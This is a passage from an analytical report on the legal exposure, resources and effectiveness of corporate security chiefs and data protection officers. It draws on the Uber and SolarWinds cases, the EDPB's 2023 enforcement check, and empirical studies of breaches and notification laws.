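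Legal exposure can also make officers less candid. Industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Suppose a CISO writes to the finance director that a third of staff accounts have more access than they need, hoping for money to fix the problem. If the company's website promises strict access controls, the memo could become evidence of fraud. The CISO could get the website corrected, as the SEC would want, but it would be easier to stop writing such memos, which would make the weakness less likely to be fixed.

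Sullivan's conviction gives officers a reason to keep written records, because someone who reported a breach promptly will want to prove it. The SolarWinds case gave them a reason to write less, and although its dismissal weakened that reason, private plaintiffs can still search a company's internal documents for contradictions with its public statements.

### A data protection officer in the same position

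A DPO faces much less personal risk than a security chief, because the GDPR holds the controller liable for violations and forbids it to punish the DPO for doing the job. If managers at a European company wanted to hide a breach like Uber's, the DPO could object and ask the supervisory authority for advice.

Sullivan advises American CISOs to demand transparency and to quit if their company ignores them. Quitting costs the officer a salary and leaves the company without the person who objected, whereas a DPO can object and stay. But the GDPR protects DPOs only for performing their tasks, so it would not protect one who paid hackers for their silence and misled a regulator, as Sullivan did.

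One drawback of protecting DPOs from blame is that they cannot persuade managers by arguing that both share the risk. Managers who reject a DPO's advice know that the DPO will not be blamed for the result.

Lawmakers could give CISOs some of the same protection while leaving them in charge of security. A rule could bar companies from dismissing a CISO for warning the board or a regulator, and still leave the CISO liable for lying to either. India requires a reasonable minimum term for CISOs, which is a step in this direction.

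### How security chiefs responded

Orrick received 186 letters before sentencing Sullivan, and more than 50 CISOs signed at least one of them. Some feared they could be prosecuted just for doing their jobs. Sullivan's lawyer said others expected companies to define responsibilities more clearly and share accountability more widely.

The end of the SolarWinds case sent "a wave of relief through corporate security offices", according to SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*. Tannenbaum and Rudawski, partners at the law firm A&O Shearman, advised companies not to relax too much. State and sector regulators may step in where the SEC has pulled back, shareholders can still sue, and a later administration could change the SEC's priorities again. The SEC's 2023 disclosure rules, which came after the statements at issue in SolarWinds, also give opponents more disclosures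 to compare with companies' practices.

Security chiefs can also seek protection against the cost of a case. An indemnity is a company's promise to cover an officer's legal costs and sometimes a settlement. Directors' and officers' insurance covers similar costs and is most useful if the company is insolvent or refuses to pay. A CISO several levels below the board needs to check that both apply, because contracts and policies may define "officer" narrowly.

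This protection is most useful to someone like Brown, who faced two years of litigation that ended without a finding against him. It is much less useful to someone like Sullivan, because policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it, and they cannot remove a criminal record.

Insurance and indemnities do not give a CISO more say before a breach. Sullivan told the court that many security executives never reach the level he did, "where my voice was actually heard inside the company", and that some may be afraid because they could not stand up to their bosses. To have authority, these executives would need direct access to the board and a say over what the company tells the public.

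Tannenbaum and Rudawski recommend that companies tie their public statements to verified technical facts and document how they decide whether an incident is material. If a company requires its CISO to check the security page before publication and keeps any objections on file, the CISO can correct a false claim or at least prove they tried.

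## What did regulators find when they checked data protection officers?

European law gives DPOs a direct reporting line to top management, which many security chiefs lack. Twenty-five supervisory authorities checked in 2023 whether organisations provide this, along with the time, money and information DPOs need. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinated the check and published the results in January 2024 in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*.

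### Who answered

The authorities drafted a common questionnaire, which most of them used, and contacted 42,875 organisations and 19,087 DPOs. They received 17,490 replies, from 15,108 of the organisations (about 35%) and 2,382 of the DPOs (about 12%).

Most replies therefore came from employers describing their own conduct to a regulator that could fine many of them up to €10 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover if higher, for breaking the rules on DPOs. Phil Lee, who runs the consultancy Digiphile, told the IAPP that organisations had "an obvious incentive" to present their compliance well, since a poor answer could lead to a formal investigation. Organisations that neglect data protection may also be less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

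Only 12 organisations admitted that they had no DPO although the law required one. Some said they hired outside help when they thought they needed it, or that their DPO had quit and they could not find another. The EDPB considered it "highly unlikely" that these answers reflected the true extent of the problem. In 2020, Ireland's regulator had itself checked almost 250 public bodies and found 77 potentially breaking the rules on designating a DPO.

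Each authority also chose whom to ask. Ireland's sent questionnaires to 100 organisations (Miller, 2024, *EDPB Adopts Report on the Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*), while Spain's contacted every DPO registered with it. One authority processed 10 answers and another 10,257. To keep the largest samples from dominating the results, the EDPB calculated a percentage for each authority, then reported the median or mean of those percentages. A median of 46% of DPOs working full time therefore means that about half the authorities found a higher share and half a lower one, not that 46% of Europe's DPOs work full time.

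Authorities that formally investigated a few organisations got more favourable answers about compliance than those that ran large anonymous surveys. Organisations may have answered more carefully when the regulator knew who they were. Or the investigated organisations may have complied better than most, since Austria's regulator, for example, examined only eleven banks.

Officers gave less favourable answers than employers did on the same questions. The figures below are means of the national percentages.

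| Answer | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO has a written description of the tasks | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| The DPO always has enough information to do the job | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The DPO takes part in all data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |

Employers' optimism probably explains part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the columns mostly compare different countries. Sixteen authorities asked only organisations, seven asked only DPOs and two asked both.

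### Time, money and training

The median share of DPOs who worked full time was 46%, and the median share who served several organisations was 34%. One DPO may serve six small schools well, but the regulators found some DPOs with far too many clients. Hungary's authority knew of DPOs who had each been designated by more than 100 controllers. Slovenia's described outside DPOs who had a hundred or more small clients and offered only a basic service, and said the clients did not ask for anything better.

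The shortage of time was clearest in Croatia, whose results appear in the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF DPO* (2024). The CEF, or Coordinated Enforcement Framework, is the EDPB's scheme for joint checks. Of about 3,000 Croatian respondents, 83% said that being a DPO was not their main task, and 31% could spend less than 5% of their working time on it, or under two hours in a 40-hour week. The Croatian authority said that most received no extra pay for the work.

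Public bodies gave their DPOs fewer resources than private organisations did. In the surveys by the four authorities that asked only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient. The average was 66% for the six authorities that asked only public bodies. Public-sector DPOs were also less likely to have a deputy (36% against 56%) or a budget (27% against 57%). In Belgium, where the regulator asked both sectors, 61% of public-sector respondents called their resources insufficient, against 33% in the private sector. The GDPR's requirement to appoint a DPO is strictest for public authorities, the organisations that support their DPOs least.

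The results on training were more mixed. The most common answer was more than 32 hours a year, given by a median of 25% of respondents, while a median of 4% received no training. In Croatia 17% received none, and another 29% said that they had no expert knowledge of data protection and that their organisation had appointed a DPO because the law required it.

### What DPOs do, and who listens

Nearly every DPO was tasked with informing and advising the organisation about its legal duties, with a median of 97%. Monitoring how the organisation carries out data protection impact assessments had the lowest median, at 70%, and in one country only 31% of respondents assigned it. The GDPR requires both tasks. Some organisations may never have needed an impact assessment, and the EDPB could not distinguish them from those that left the DPO out.

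Many DPOs did work that belongs to the controller. A median of 33% drafted or carried out impact assessments, and 17% took part in decisions about how the organisation used personal data. In Ireland, some DPOs were also general managers, finance chiefs or chief executives, which creates the kind of conflict of interest that the EU's Court of Justice ruled on in the X-FAB case. A median of 14% received instructions on how to do their job, which the GDPR forbids. In Croatia, 35% did.

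A median of 23% of respondents said the organisation involved the DPO in data protection issues all the time, and 28% said 75–99% of the time. These percentages are rough because the authorities did not define what counted as an issue. One respondent may have counted every customer request and another only new projects.

When organisations did ask for advice, they said they usually took it. A median of 54% said they followed the DPO's opinions very well, and 36% said well. But only 35% said they always recorded their reasons for rejecting advice, and 21% did not know or would not answer. Irish organisations did better, with nearly 75% of DPOs reporting that they documented why management had not followed their advice.

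DPOs most often reported to top management once or twice a year, with a median of 46%. That is not obviously too little, since New York requires its security chiefs to report to the board in writing only once a year. More worryingly, an average of 17% said they expected no reports from the DPO, and in four countries 30% or more said so. Three authorities found DPOs who had to report to lower levels of management. At least one regulator saw organisation charts that linked the DPO to top management only by a "dotted line", which left it unclear whether the DPO could report there directly.

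Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its DPO for doing the job. Slovenia's regulator heard of one case among 895 respondents. These figures probably understate the problem, because employers gave most of the answers and a dismissed DPO is unlikely to receive the questionnaire. For *Il faut sauver le soldat DPO !* (2023), Bruno Rasle, a former DPO, interviewed 26 DPOs in serious difficulty, some of them isolated or dismissed. Because he chose them for that reason, his study can help explain how these conflicts develop but cannot show how often they happen.

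### Why the regulators disagreed

Ten authorities judged their results positive or satisfactory overall, and four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The ten included the Austrian authority, which asked eleven banks, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which asked only the EU's own institutions, where DPOs had been mandatory for two decades. The four included the Czech authority, which asked ministries, and the Greek authority, which asked public bodies.

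This pattern fits the gap between public and private resources, but Denmark is an exception, since its regulator surveyed municipalities and was satisfied. The Portuguese regulator found reasonable awareness but "a significant deficit" in compliance. That combination is plausible, because a manager can know that a DPO needs time for the job and still assign the officer other work.

The Irish, Latvian and Maltese authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor all found that organisations generally follow their DPOs' advice. The EDPB called the overall results "encouraging" when it announced them in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most DPOs said they had the skills and means to do the job, although the EDPB added that "too many" did not.

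### Enforcing the duty to appoint

Regulators have found it fairly easy to make public bodies name a DPO. They can compare a list of public bodies with their own register of DPOs and write to those that are missing. After Ireland's regulator contacted the 77 bodies it had identified, the share of public bodies that met the requirements rose from 69% to 96%. The regulator later reprimanded one of them.

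In 2022, Slovenia's regulator found about 520 public bodies that had not told it who their DPO was. It emailed them twice, giving them a month to respond, and received about 400 new notices. It could not be sure the emails had prompted them all, but 150 arrived in the first two weeks, which suggests most were a response. At that point it had no power to fine organisations over their DPOs. France's regulator, the CNIL, went further in May 2022 and ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO. Portugal's regulator fined local governments and other public bodies that had not appointed one.

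Making organisations support their DPOs is harder. The French authority told the EDPB that proving a DPO has insufficient resources, for example, takes a thorough analysis. It also struggled to find the right organisations to investigate unless a current or former DPO complained. Current DPOs may be reluctant to complain.

The Belgian regulator has brought cases specifically about the position of data protection officers (DPOs). Of eight Belgian decisions on DPOs between April 2020 and August 2023, only one concerned a failure to appoint one. The others dealt with matters such as independence, support and reporting to top management. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, had mostly treated the DPO's position as an aggravating circumstance or a side finding in cases about something else, such as the tax administration's blacklist.

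Ten authorities opened, continued or planned formal investigations as part of the 2023 check. Croatia had 417 enforcement actions under way, Greece was investigating 31 public bodies and Sweden 48 organisations. Hungary had opened 29 inquiries into whether public bodies had appointed a DPO and published the contact details. The EDPB expected some of these cases to end in orders or fines, but most were unfinished when it published the results. The 417 Croatian cases therefore indicate how much the regulator thought worth pursuing, but do not establish how many organisations broke the law.

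Croatian law also bars the regulator from fining public authorities. The regulator reported that some of them ignored the GDPR and cited this immunity. Many waited until a new IT system was almost finished before asking the regulator to confirm that it was lawful. The regulator wants the power to fine them. Slovenia's regulator likewise said that organisations had neglected their DPOs because it previously could not issue fines.

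Both regulators were arguing for their own powers. Ireland's success suggests a letter can be enough to get a DPO appointed, but giving the DPO a day a week and a training budget costs money every year, so the threat of a fine may matter more for time and training. Private organisations in Croatia, which do face fines, had better-informed DPOs who spent more time on the job. The regulator attributed this mainly to fear of fines and bad publicity, though companies also tend to have more money than schools and clinics, which could explain some of the difference.

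### French surveys since 2021

France has the best series of later surveys. In autumn 2021 the public training agency Afpa surveyed 1,811 DPOs, of whom 1,306 worked inside one organisation, 248 were shared between organisations and 257 were external, according to Afpa's *Évolution de la fonction de Délégué à la Protection des Données* (2022). A third had received no GDPR training since 2016. The labour ministry had the survey repeated in 2024, according to a French professional association's *La dernière étude du ministère du Travail réalisée par l’AFPA* (2024).

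The most recent results come from a 2025 survey, published in CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026), which found that 66% of DPOs had no budget. Among internal and shared DPOs, 85% did the job part-time, and 60% spent a quarter of their working time or less on it. In a five-day week, that is at most a day and a quarter for advice, training, audits and the other tasks the GDPR assigns to them.

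These figures look much worse than the EDPB's median of 46% full-time, but they do not prove that conditions deteriorated after 2023. The French survey covered DPOs in one country and excluded external ones from its working-time figures, while the EDPB combined national results that came mostly from employers. Lack of a budget was already common in Belgium in 2023, when 59% of respondents reported that their organisation had allocated none.

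The EDPB also noticed in its 2023 check that some organisations were giving DPOs new roles under the EU's AI Act and other digital laws, and warned that this could worsen conflicts of interest and the shortage of resources. A DPO who has only a day a week for data protection would have to spend some of it on AI, unless the employer adds hours.

Regulators have also tried to improve how DPOs report to top management. The EDPB had suggested a template for these reports, and the CNIL has since published one, *Modèle de rapport d’activité du délégué / de la déléguée* (2026). It is optional and covers the main data protection issues, the DPO's working conditions, the steps taken to comply and an evaluation of them. In the Telenor case, Norway's regulator used a fine instead.

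### From resources to outcomes

Surveys of this kind can identify posts that are very unlikely to achieve much. In Slovenia, 181 of 895 respondents said the organisation consulted the DPO on less than 5% of data protection issues. Those DPOs cannot have influenced many decisions, however much they know. In Hungary, most DPOs had done no internal audit since their appointment, or had kept no record of one, so their employers had little evidence from them about whether staff followed the rules.

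It is much harder to tell from such answers how much time a DPO needs, because the authorities' common questionnaire did not cover the organisation's size, what it did with personal data or how sensitive the data were. Two hours a week might be enough for a small music school but far too little for a hospital. In Croatia, 87% of DPOs received no more than ten requests a year from people asking about their data rights. The regulator thought this reflected low public awareness of DPOs, but some of these organisations may have held little data that anyone wanted to ask about.

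Survey answers about whether management follows the DPO's advice have a similar weakness. If a DPO approves whatever the marketing department proposes, management can truthfully report that it follows the DPO's opinions very well. A DPO who objects to unlawful projects will sometimes be overruled, which lowers the score. The surveys did not measure whether the advice was correct or whether anyone benefited when the organisation followed it.

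To connect DPOs with outcomes, researchers would have to match the survey answers with records from the same organisations, such as complaints, inspection findings and the time taken to answer requests. Regulators already hold much of this information. They could check, for instance, whether complaints about some municipalities fell after the municipalities gave their DPOs more hours, compared with complaints about similar municipalities that did not. The large surveys cannot be used this way because they were anonymous, and the formal investigations covered too few organisations.

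Even a good measure of resources would miss some failures. The Dutch tax administration had a DPO, so it would have counted as compliant in a tally of appointments, but its managers bypassed the DPO over the fraud blacklist.

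## Do organisations with a security or privacy officer have fewer breaches?

No study has yet shown that a legal duty to appoint a security chief or a DPO reduces breaches. Researchers have mostly studied related questions, such as whether companies do better when the chief executive understands IT, or whether hospitals gain more from security spending they choose than from spending the law requires. Simply comparing organisations that have an officer with those that do not gives misleading answers.

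### Why the simple comparison misleads

A company often appoints a security chief because it has just had a breach, as Target and some others in Karanja and Rosso's hiring data did. This reverse causation can make CISOs look ineffective. Target had a new CISO just after the theft, so someone comparing American retailers in 2014 might have wrongly concluded that CISOs do no good.

Counting only the breaches that follow an appointment removes part of the problem, but firms also appoint CISOs when they see danger around them. In *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, Gao (2023) found that companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American firms, were more likely to bring a CISO into top management when other firms in their industry had done so or had suffered breaches. If attackers turn to an industry, its firms may appoint CISOs one year and suffer breaches the next, even if the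 CISOs do their jobs well.

Large firms are also more likely to employ a CISO and to suffer a breach, since they hold more data and attract more thieves. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, compared S&P 1500 firms that reported a breach with those that did not. The typical breached firm had about six and a half times the assets of the typical unbreached one. Each doubling of a firm's assets raised the odds of a reported breach by about two-thirds.

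Researchers can adjust for size, but it is much harder to adjust for the detection effect, the rise in recorded breaches that comes from looking for them more carefully. Suppose two similar firms would suffer the same number of breaches without a security chief, and only one hires a chief. That firm could then suffer fewer breaches than the other but record more, because it detects a larger share of them.

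| | Firm without a security chief | Firm with a security chief |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches prevented | 0 | 4 |
| Breaches that happen | 10 | 6 |
| Breaches the firm notices and reports | 3 | 5 |
| Breaches nobody notices | 7 | 1 |

The second firm has 40% fewer breaches than the first but reports 67% more. If it keeps noticing five of every six breaches, it will have to prevent more than six of the original ten to report as few as the first firm. The first firm cannot repair the seven breaches it missed or warn their victims.

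An organisation may also notice a breach and delay reporting it. Uber concealed its 2016 breach for a year, so a count of reported breaches for 2016 would have missed it. The people in charge can affect reporting too. Gao found that public companies told the SEC about breaches sooner when they paid their technology executives more, and later when they paid other executives more. Cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the first effect and strengthened the second, so it did not speed up reporting.

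Reverse causation, size and detection all make officers look less effective than they are, but other biases make them look more effective. A well-run company may appoint a CISO voluntarily and would have had fewer breaches anyway, and a CISO who fears dismissal may classify an incident as too minor to report. So a researcher who finds more breaches at firms with officers cannot tell whether officers are more effective than that finding suggests, or by how much.

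### Executives who understand IT

Haislip and colleagues encountered the detection effect when they studied executives above the CISO. Their sample contained 9,633 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) from 2005 to 2013, of which 127 included a reported breach. They counted an executive as having IT expertise if the executive had a degree in a field such as computer science or had held an IT job. They estimated how such executives and board technology committees changed the odds of a reported breach, adjusting for size, profitability, industry and year.

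| Characteristic of the firm | Firm-years | Firm-years with a reported breach | Odds of a reported breach, compared with other firms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with IT expertise | 676 | about 12 | 1.7 times as high | 0.06 |
| Technology committee on the board | 230 | about 5 | 2.9 times as high | 0.006 |
| Finance chief with IT expertise | 554 | about 4 | about half as high | 0.07 |

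The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the committee result meets that threshold.

Haislip and colleagues interpreted the higher odds as better detection by chief executives and committees, and the lower odds as better prevention by finance chiefs. They had predicted this pattern, reasoning that chief executives set the tone for monitoring while finance chiefs run the controls. But the figures would fit equally well if firms whose chief executives came from IT were more exposed to attack, and finance chiefs who understood IT were better at keeping small incidents out of the public record. Haislip and colleagues accept that they could not rule out a higher true rate of breaches at the firms with chief executives from IT.

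The numbers are also very small. The finding on finance chiefs rests on about four breaches, so two more breaches would have changed it considerably. Haislip and colleagues noted that no firm reported a breach in the 40 or so firm-years when it had both a technology committee and a chief executive or finance chief with IT expertise. Since breaches occurred in only 1.3% of all firm-years, one would expect none in a group that small.

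Haislip and colleagues extended the period to 2017 in a later journal article, *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, and only their finding on finance chiefs stayed the same. Chief executives with IT expertise were now associated with fewer breaches, as were CIOs in top management. The earlier study had found no link for CIOs.

The two papers may differ because detection changed. By 2017 nearly every state had a notification law, and boards had seen what happened to Target, so firms without an expert at the top may have caught up in finding and reporting breaches. The remaining difference would then mostly reflect prevention. A simpler explanation is that the first result, which rests on a dozen breaches and has a p-value of 0.06, was partly chance. The later paper deserves more weight because it covers more years and compares pairs of similar firms.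 But it still counts reported breaches, so it does not measure how many happened.

ISTARI's *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches* summarises a study in which firms that publicly disclosed having a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach. Among firms with a CIO, breaches were less likely if the CIO had worked in technology before, sat on an outside board or had held the post for longer. This suggests that a CIO's experience may matter more than simply having a CIO, though better firms may also attract more experienced CIOs.

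### Security chiefs, share prices and costs

There is less evidence on CISOs. *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?*, a January 2025 literature review, calls research on the role "nascent". Some of that research cannot test whether CISOs prevent breaches, such as *The role of the chief information security officer* (Karanja, 2017), which studied only firms that had already had one.

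Gao's S&P 1500 study, among the most careful on CISOs in top management, found that innovation rose on average after a CISO joined the top team. The journal version, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, reports the same result. This counters the complaint that security chiefs only slow a business down, but it does not show whether these firms became harder to attack.

Gao also found that firms that gave more attention to security tended to have lower operating income, but the link was weaker where the CISO reported to someone outside IT. This gives some support to Steve Katz's objection to putting the CISO under the CIO, although Gao's outcome measure was profit, not security.

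Investors seem to like the appointments, at least for a few days. *The Impact of CISO Appointment Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, is an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price its earlier relationship to the market would predict. It covers 37 announcements between 2012 and 2019, most of them from the last three years of that period. From the day before the announcement to the day after, the shares gained an average of 0.8% more than predicted, and those of the 17 financial firms gained 1.8% more. Ford and colleagues estimate that the announcements raised a company's market value by a median of $94 million and a mean of $318 million.

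The effect is fragile. Only 22 of the 37 companies gained in those three days, and the average gain was not statistically significant over any longer period, up to 20 trading days. Ford and colleagues tried ten periods before choosing the three-day one for further analysis, which makes a chance result more likely. Ford also notes that recent studies put the average fall in share price after a data breach at about 0.3%. If the estimated gain were right, hiring a CISO would raise a company's share price more than twice as much as a breach lowers it, which is hard to believe. Even a solid result would only show what investors expect of a CISO.

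The most quotable figures come from the Ponemon Institute's surveys of what breaches cost companies. *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* (Prince, 2010) reports the institute's findings on breaches in 2009 in five countries. Where the CISO led the response, the cost per compromised record was 21% lower on average, 33% lower in the United States and 45% lower in Germany. Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, said that without a single point of accountability, each department may handle security differently. The FTC later made much the same argument for requiring one Qualified Individual.

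The encryption company PGP, which commissioned the research, had an interest in persuading companies to take security spending seriously. All the companies studied had suffered a breach, so the figures cannot show whether CISOs prevent breaches. Only 40% of the US companies put a CISO in charge of the response. Companies that did so, in any country, probably also had better plans and more staff.

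Cost per record is also a poor measure for comparing companies. Suppose every breach costs $1 million in lawyers and investigators, plus $50 for each record. A breach of 10,000 records then costs $150 per record, and a breach of 100,000 costs $60, even though the second costs four times as much in total. If CISOs mostly work at large companies, which lose more records at a time, breaches at companies with a CISO would cost less per record however well the CISO managed them.

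Another Ponemon study, for the security company Centrify, tracked the share prices of 113 companies after a breach. According to DataIQ's *The $4 difference*, shares in companies with strong security fell by no more than 3% and recovered within a week, while those with weak security fell by as much as 6.9%. Having a CISO was one item in the security score, alongside training and audits, so the result doesn't show how much the CISO contributed.

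The closest test of the FTC's argument is a study of universities by Liu and colleagues, which found fewer breaches at institutions that made their IT decisions centrally (described in Hydari, Liang and Telang, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, 2024). That supports putting one office in charge, whether or not the law requires it and whatever its head's title.

### Hospitals and required investment

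Researchers cannot use American hospitals to compare organisations with and without a security official, because the HIPAA Security Rule requires every hospital to name one. But hospitals differ in how much they spend on security, when, and why. Researchers have detailed data on the systems hospitals buy, and hospitals must disclose their breaches.

In a 2014 study, Kwon and Johnson examined data from 2005 to 2009 on 2,386 healthcare organisations, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They used a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate how much different factors raised or lowered the risk of a security failure at any given time. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one. Johnson adds in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that the earlier investments were more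 cost-effective.

Kwon and Johnson also found that outside pressure weakened the benefit of investing early, and concluded that voluntary investments achieve more than involuntary ones. One explanation is that a hospital that buys encryption because it worries about stolen laptops will make sure staff use it, while one that buys it to satisfy an inspector may do no more once it can prove the purchase. But hospitals that invest without being told to are probably better run in other ways, which would lower their failure rates whatever they bought.

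Under either explanation, researchers who study only companies that chose to hire a CISO or DPO will probably overestimate what a mandate can achieve, because a mandate mainly adds officers at companies that did not want one. But those companies may have the most basic weaknesses to fix, so even a half-hearted appointment could prevent some breaches.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined how hospitals use the security technology they buy. The sample covered more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Investment was measured by the number of listed security technologies, such as encryption and firewalls, that each hospital had in service.

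The researchers expected hospitals with more of these technologies to have fewer breaches, but found that they had more. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. To check whether breaches had led hospitals to buy the technology, the researchers compared purchases in one year with breaches in later years, and breaches in one year with purchases in later years. The results barely changed. This test addresses reverse causation, but not the possibility that the technologies helped hospitals detect more breaches. One of them was an intrusion detection system, which is meant to find breaches that a hospital would otherwise miss.

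Angst and colleagues then divided the hospitals into substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, and symbolic adopters, which install it mainly to look legitimate to outsiders. Among symbolic adopters, more investment was associated with a rising likelihood of breaches over time. Among substantive adopters, the likelihood did not rise significantly and levelled off after about a year. By 2013, the estimated annual probability of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher for a symbolic adopter with average investment than for a substantive one.

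These results fit the worry that a required post may exist only for show, but they do not establish it. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches developed over time, and the researchers then labelled the groups "symbolic" and "substantive" adopters. Nobody observed which kind of adopter each hospital was. To support the labels, the researchers showed that smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in the "symbolic" group, as their theory predicted. They had expected the same of teaching hospitals, but those were more likely to be in the other group. Smaller and older hospitals might also have more breaches because they have less money.

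The 38-percentage-point gap also needs careful interpretation, because only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013. If the symbolic group's risk really was that much higher, the group can have contained at most about one hospital in twenty.

Even the number of breaches depends on how researchers count. Using the same databases for 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one breach and Angst and colleagues found 515, largely because Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a health system's parent company as a breach at every hospital it owned. They reasoned that hospitals in most systems share a patient database. This rule probably explains why their data have 202 breaches in 2006 but only 37 in 2007.

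Formal declarations of compliance have had at best a partial effect on breaches. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for using electronic health records. They found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders, such as an employee stealing patient records.

### What notification laws achieved

Laws that require firms to notify people of breaches are easier to study than laws that require an officer, because American states passed the notification laws at different times. Researchers can compare states that already had one with states that did not yet.

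Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this first. They used identity theft complaints that victims made to the FTC instead of breach counts. A notification law forces firms to disclose breaches they would have hidden, so recorded breaches rise when a law takes effect, even if security improves. Complaints avoid this detection effect because a victim's decision to complain does not depend on whether the firm noticed the breach.

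Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's estimate of how much breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft changed as they added data and refined their method. The first version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2008) found no statistically significant effect. A later version, which used half-yearly data for each of the 50 states from 2002 to 2009, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 5.7% on average. The version published in 2011 put the reduction at 6.1%, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* The effect is modest and plausible, but it is not certain because it appears only in the later versions.

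Under breach notification laws, people who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close an account, and firms may improve their security for fear of having to send notices. Only the second effect would reduce breaches, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* compares states before and after their laws between 2003 and 2018, and reports no fall in the number or size of breaches. It relies on recorded breaches, so better reporting may have hidden some of any improvement.

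Hydari and colleagues tested whether customers punish a firm that discloses a breach by studying Home Depot, an American retailer that disclosed the theft of 56 million card numbers in September 2014. They compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were farther away, reasoning that angry customers could easily switch only where a rival was nearby. Over 20 weeks, they found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

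The estimate for sales was imprecise, however, and a loss of more than 15% remained possible. The estimate for visits was more precise, and a fall of more than about 5% was unlikely. If customers rarely leave after a breach, a CISO who warns the board about lost business has a weak argument, and may do better to mention lawsuits and regulators.

Kesari (2024) found that the effect of breach notification laws depends on their details. The study used staggered adoption synthetic control, which compares each state that passes a law with a weighted mix of states that have not yet done so, chosen to match its earlier trend in identity theft. The estimated effect is the gap that opens after the law passes. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, according to the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces, while other provisions had little effect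 or made things worse. This result is useful for designing rules about officers, since it suggests that firms respond more to a regulator who hears about their breaches than to customers who do.

### Data protection officers

There is even less evidence on data protection officers (DPOs). No published study appears to isolate the effect of the DPO mandate on compliance, complaints or breaches. The closest is CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025), which draws on a January 2024 survey with 3,625 respondents and interviews with ten DPOs.

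When the survey asked DPOs about the benefits of their role, 42% said that it helped their company win contracts, rising to 50% among those whom colleagues regularly consulted. In the interviews, one DPO said that after training on phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link), the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5%. Another, at a company with revenue of €150 million, said that deleting unnecessary data under the GDPR had saved €400,000 in server costs.

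These are believable examples of how a DPO could prevent harm. But DPOs have a reason to think well of their own work, and their professional association chose the ten who gave interviews. The survey had no comparison group of companies without a DPO. Phishing clicks could also have fallen partly because the second test email was easier to spot.

The CNIL found that companies that gave their DPOs more resources reported the most benefits, and described this as a return on investment. But the extra resources may not have caused the benefits. A bank that already takes privacy seriously will probably fund its DPO well and also avoid fines, and it might have avoided them with a smaller budget.

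In *Cybersecurity* (2025), the CNIL also estimated the losses avoided through the GDPR's duty to notify people of serious breaches. It took estimates that notification reduces identity theft by between 2.5% and 6.1% and applied them to the cost of identity theft. The result was €90 million to €219 million in France since 2018, and €585 million to €1.4 billion across the EU.

The upper rate is the American estimate from 2011, and the choice of rate accounts for nearly all the width of the range. The calculation doesn't use measurements of identity theft in Europe before and after the GDPR. Some countries already required notification before the GDPR. Germany had done so since 2009, so at least part of its benefit began earlier. The figures concern notification rather than DPOs, although a DPO may help a company notify people in time.

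In a separate paper on method, CNIL (2025) accepts that the GDPR's effects probably can't be measured precisely, but argues that researchers can still identify their kind, direction and possible size. It cites the economist Garrett Johnson, who wrote in 2022 that the regulation poses major challenges for empirical research. One difficulty is that the GDPR began to apply throughout the EU on the same day, so researchers had no similar European organisations outside it for comparison.

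Researchers have also not collected the right data. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), found that official evaluations rely mainly on perceptions, while evidence about what happens inside organisations does not reach policymakers. It recommends a shared, regularly updated register of evidence.

### Designs that could isolate a mandate

Researchers could test a DPO mandate by comparing complaints about firms just below and just above its staff threshold. If the law requires a DPO once ten people in a firm handle personal data, firms with nine such people should be much like firms with ten, except that only the larger firms must appoint a DPO. Researchers would have to check for firms that keep their official count at nine to avoid the duty, since those firms might also be careless about other rules.

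A change in the threshold gives a better test, and Germany has raised its threshold more than once. Suppose a country raises it from ten people to twenty. Firms with 12 people no longer have to appoint an officer, but firms with 25 still do. If complaints per 1,000 firms rise from 8 to 11 in the first group and from 9 to 10 in the second, the estimated effect of lifting the mandate is the difference between the two increases, or two more complaints per 1,000 firms. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers can check against earlier years.

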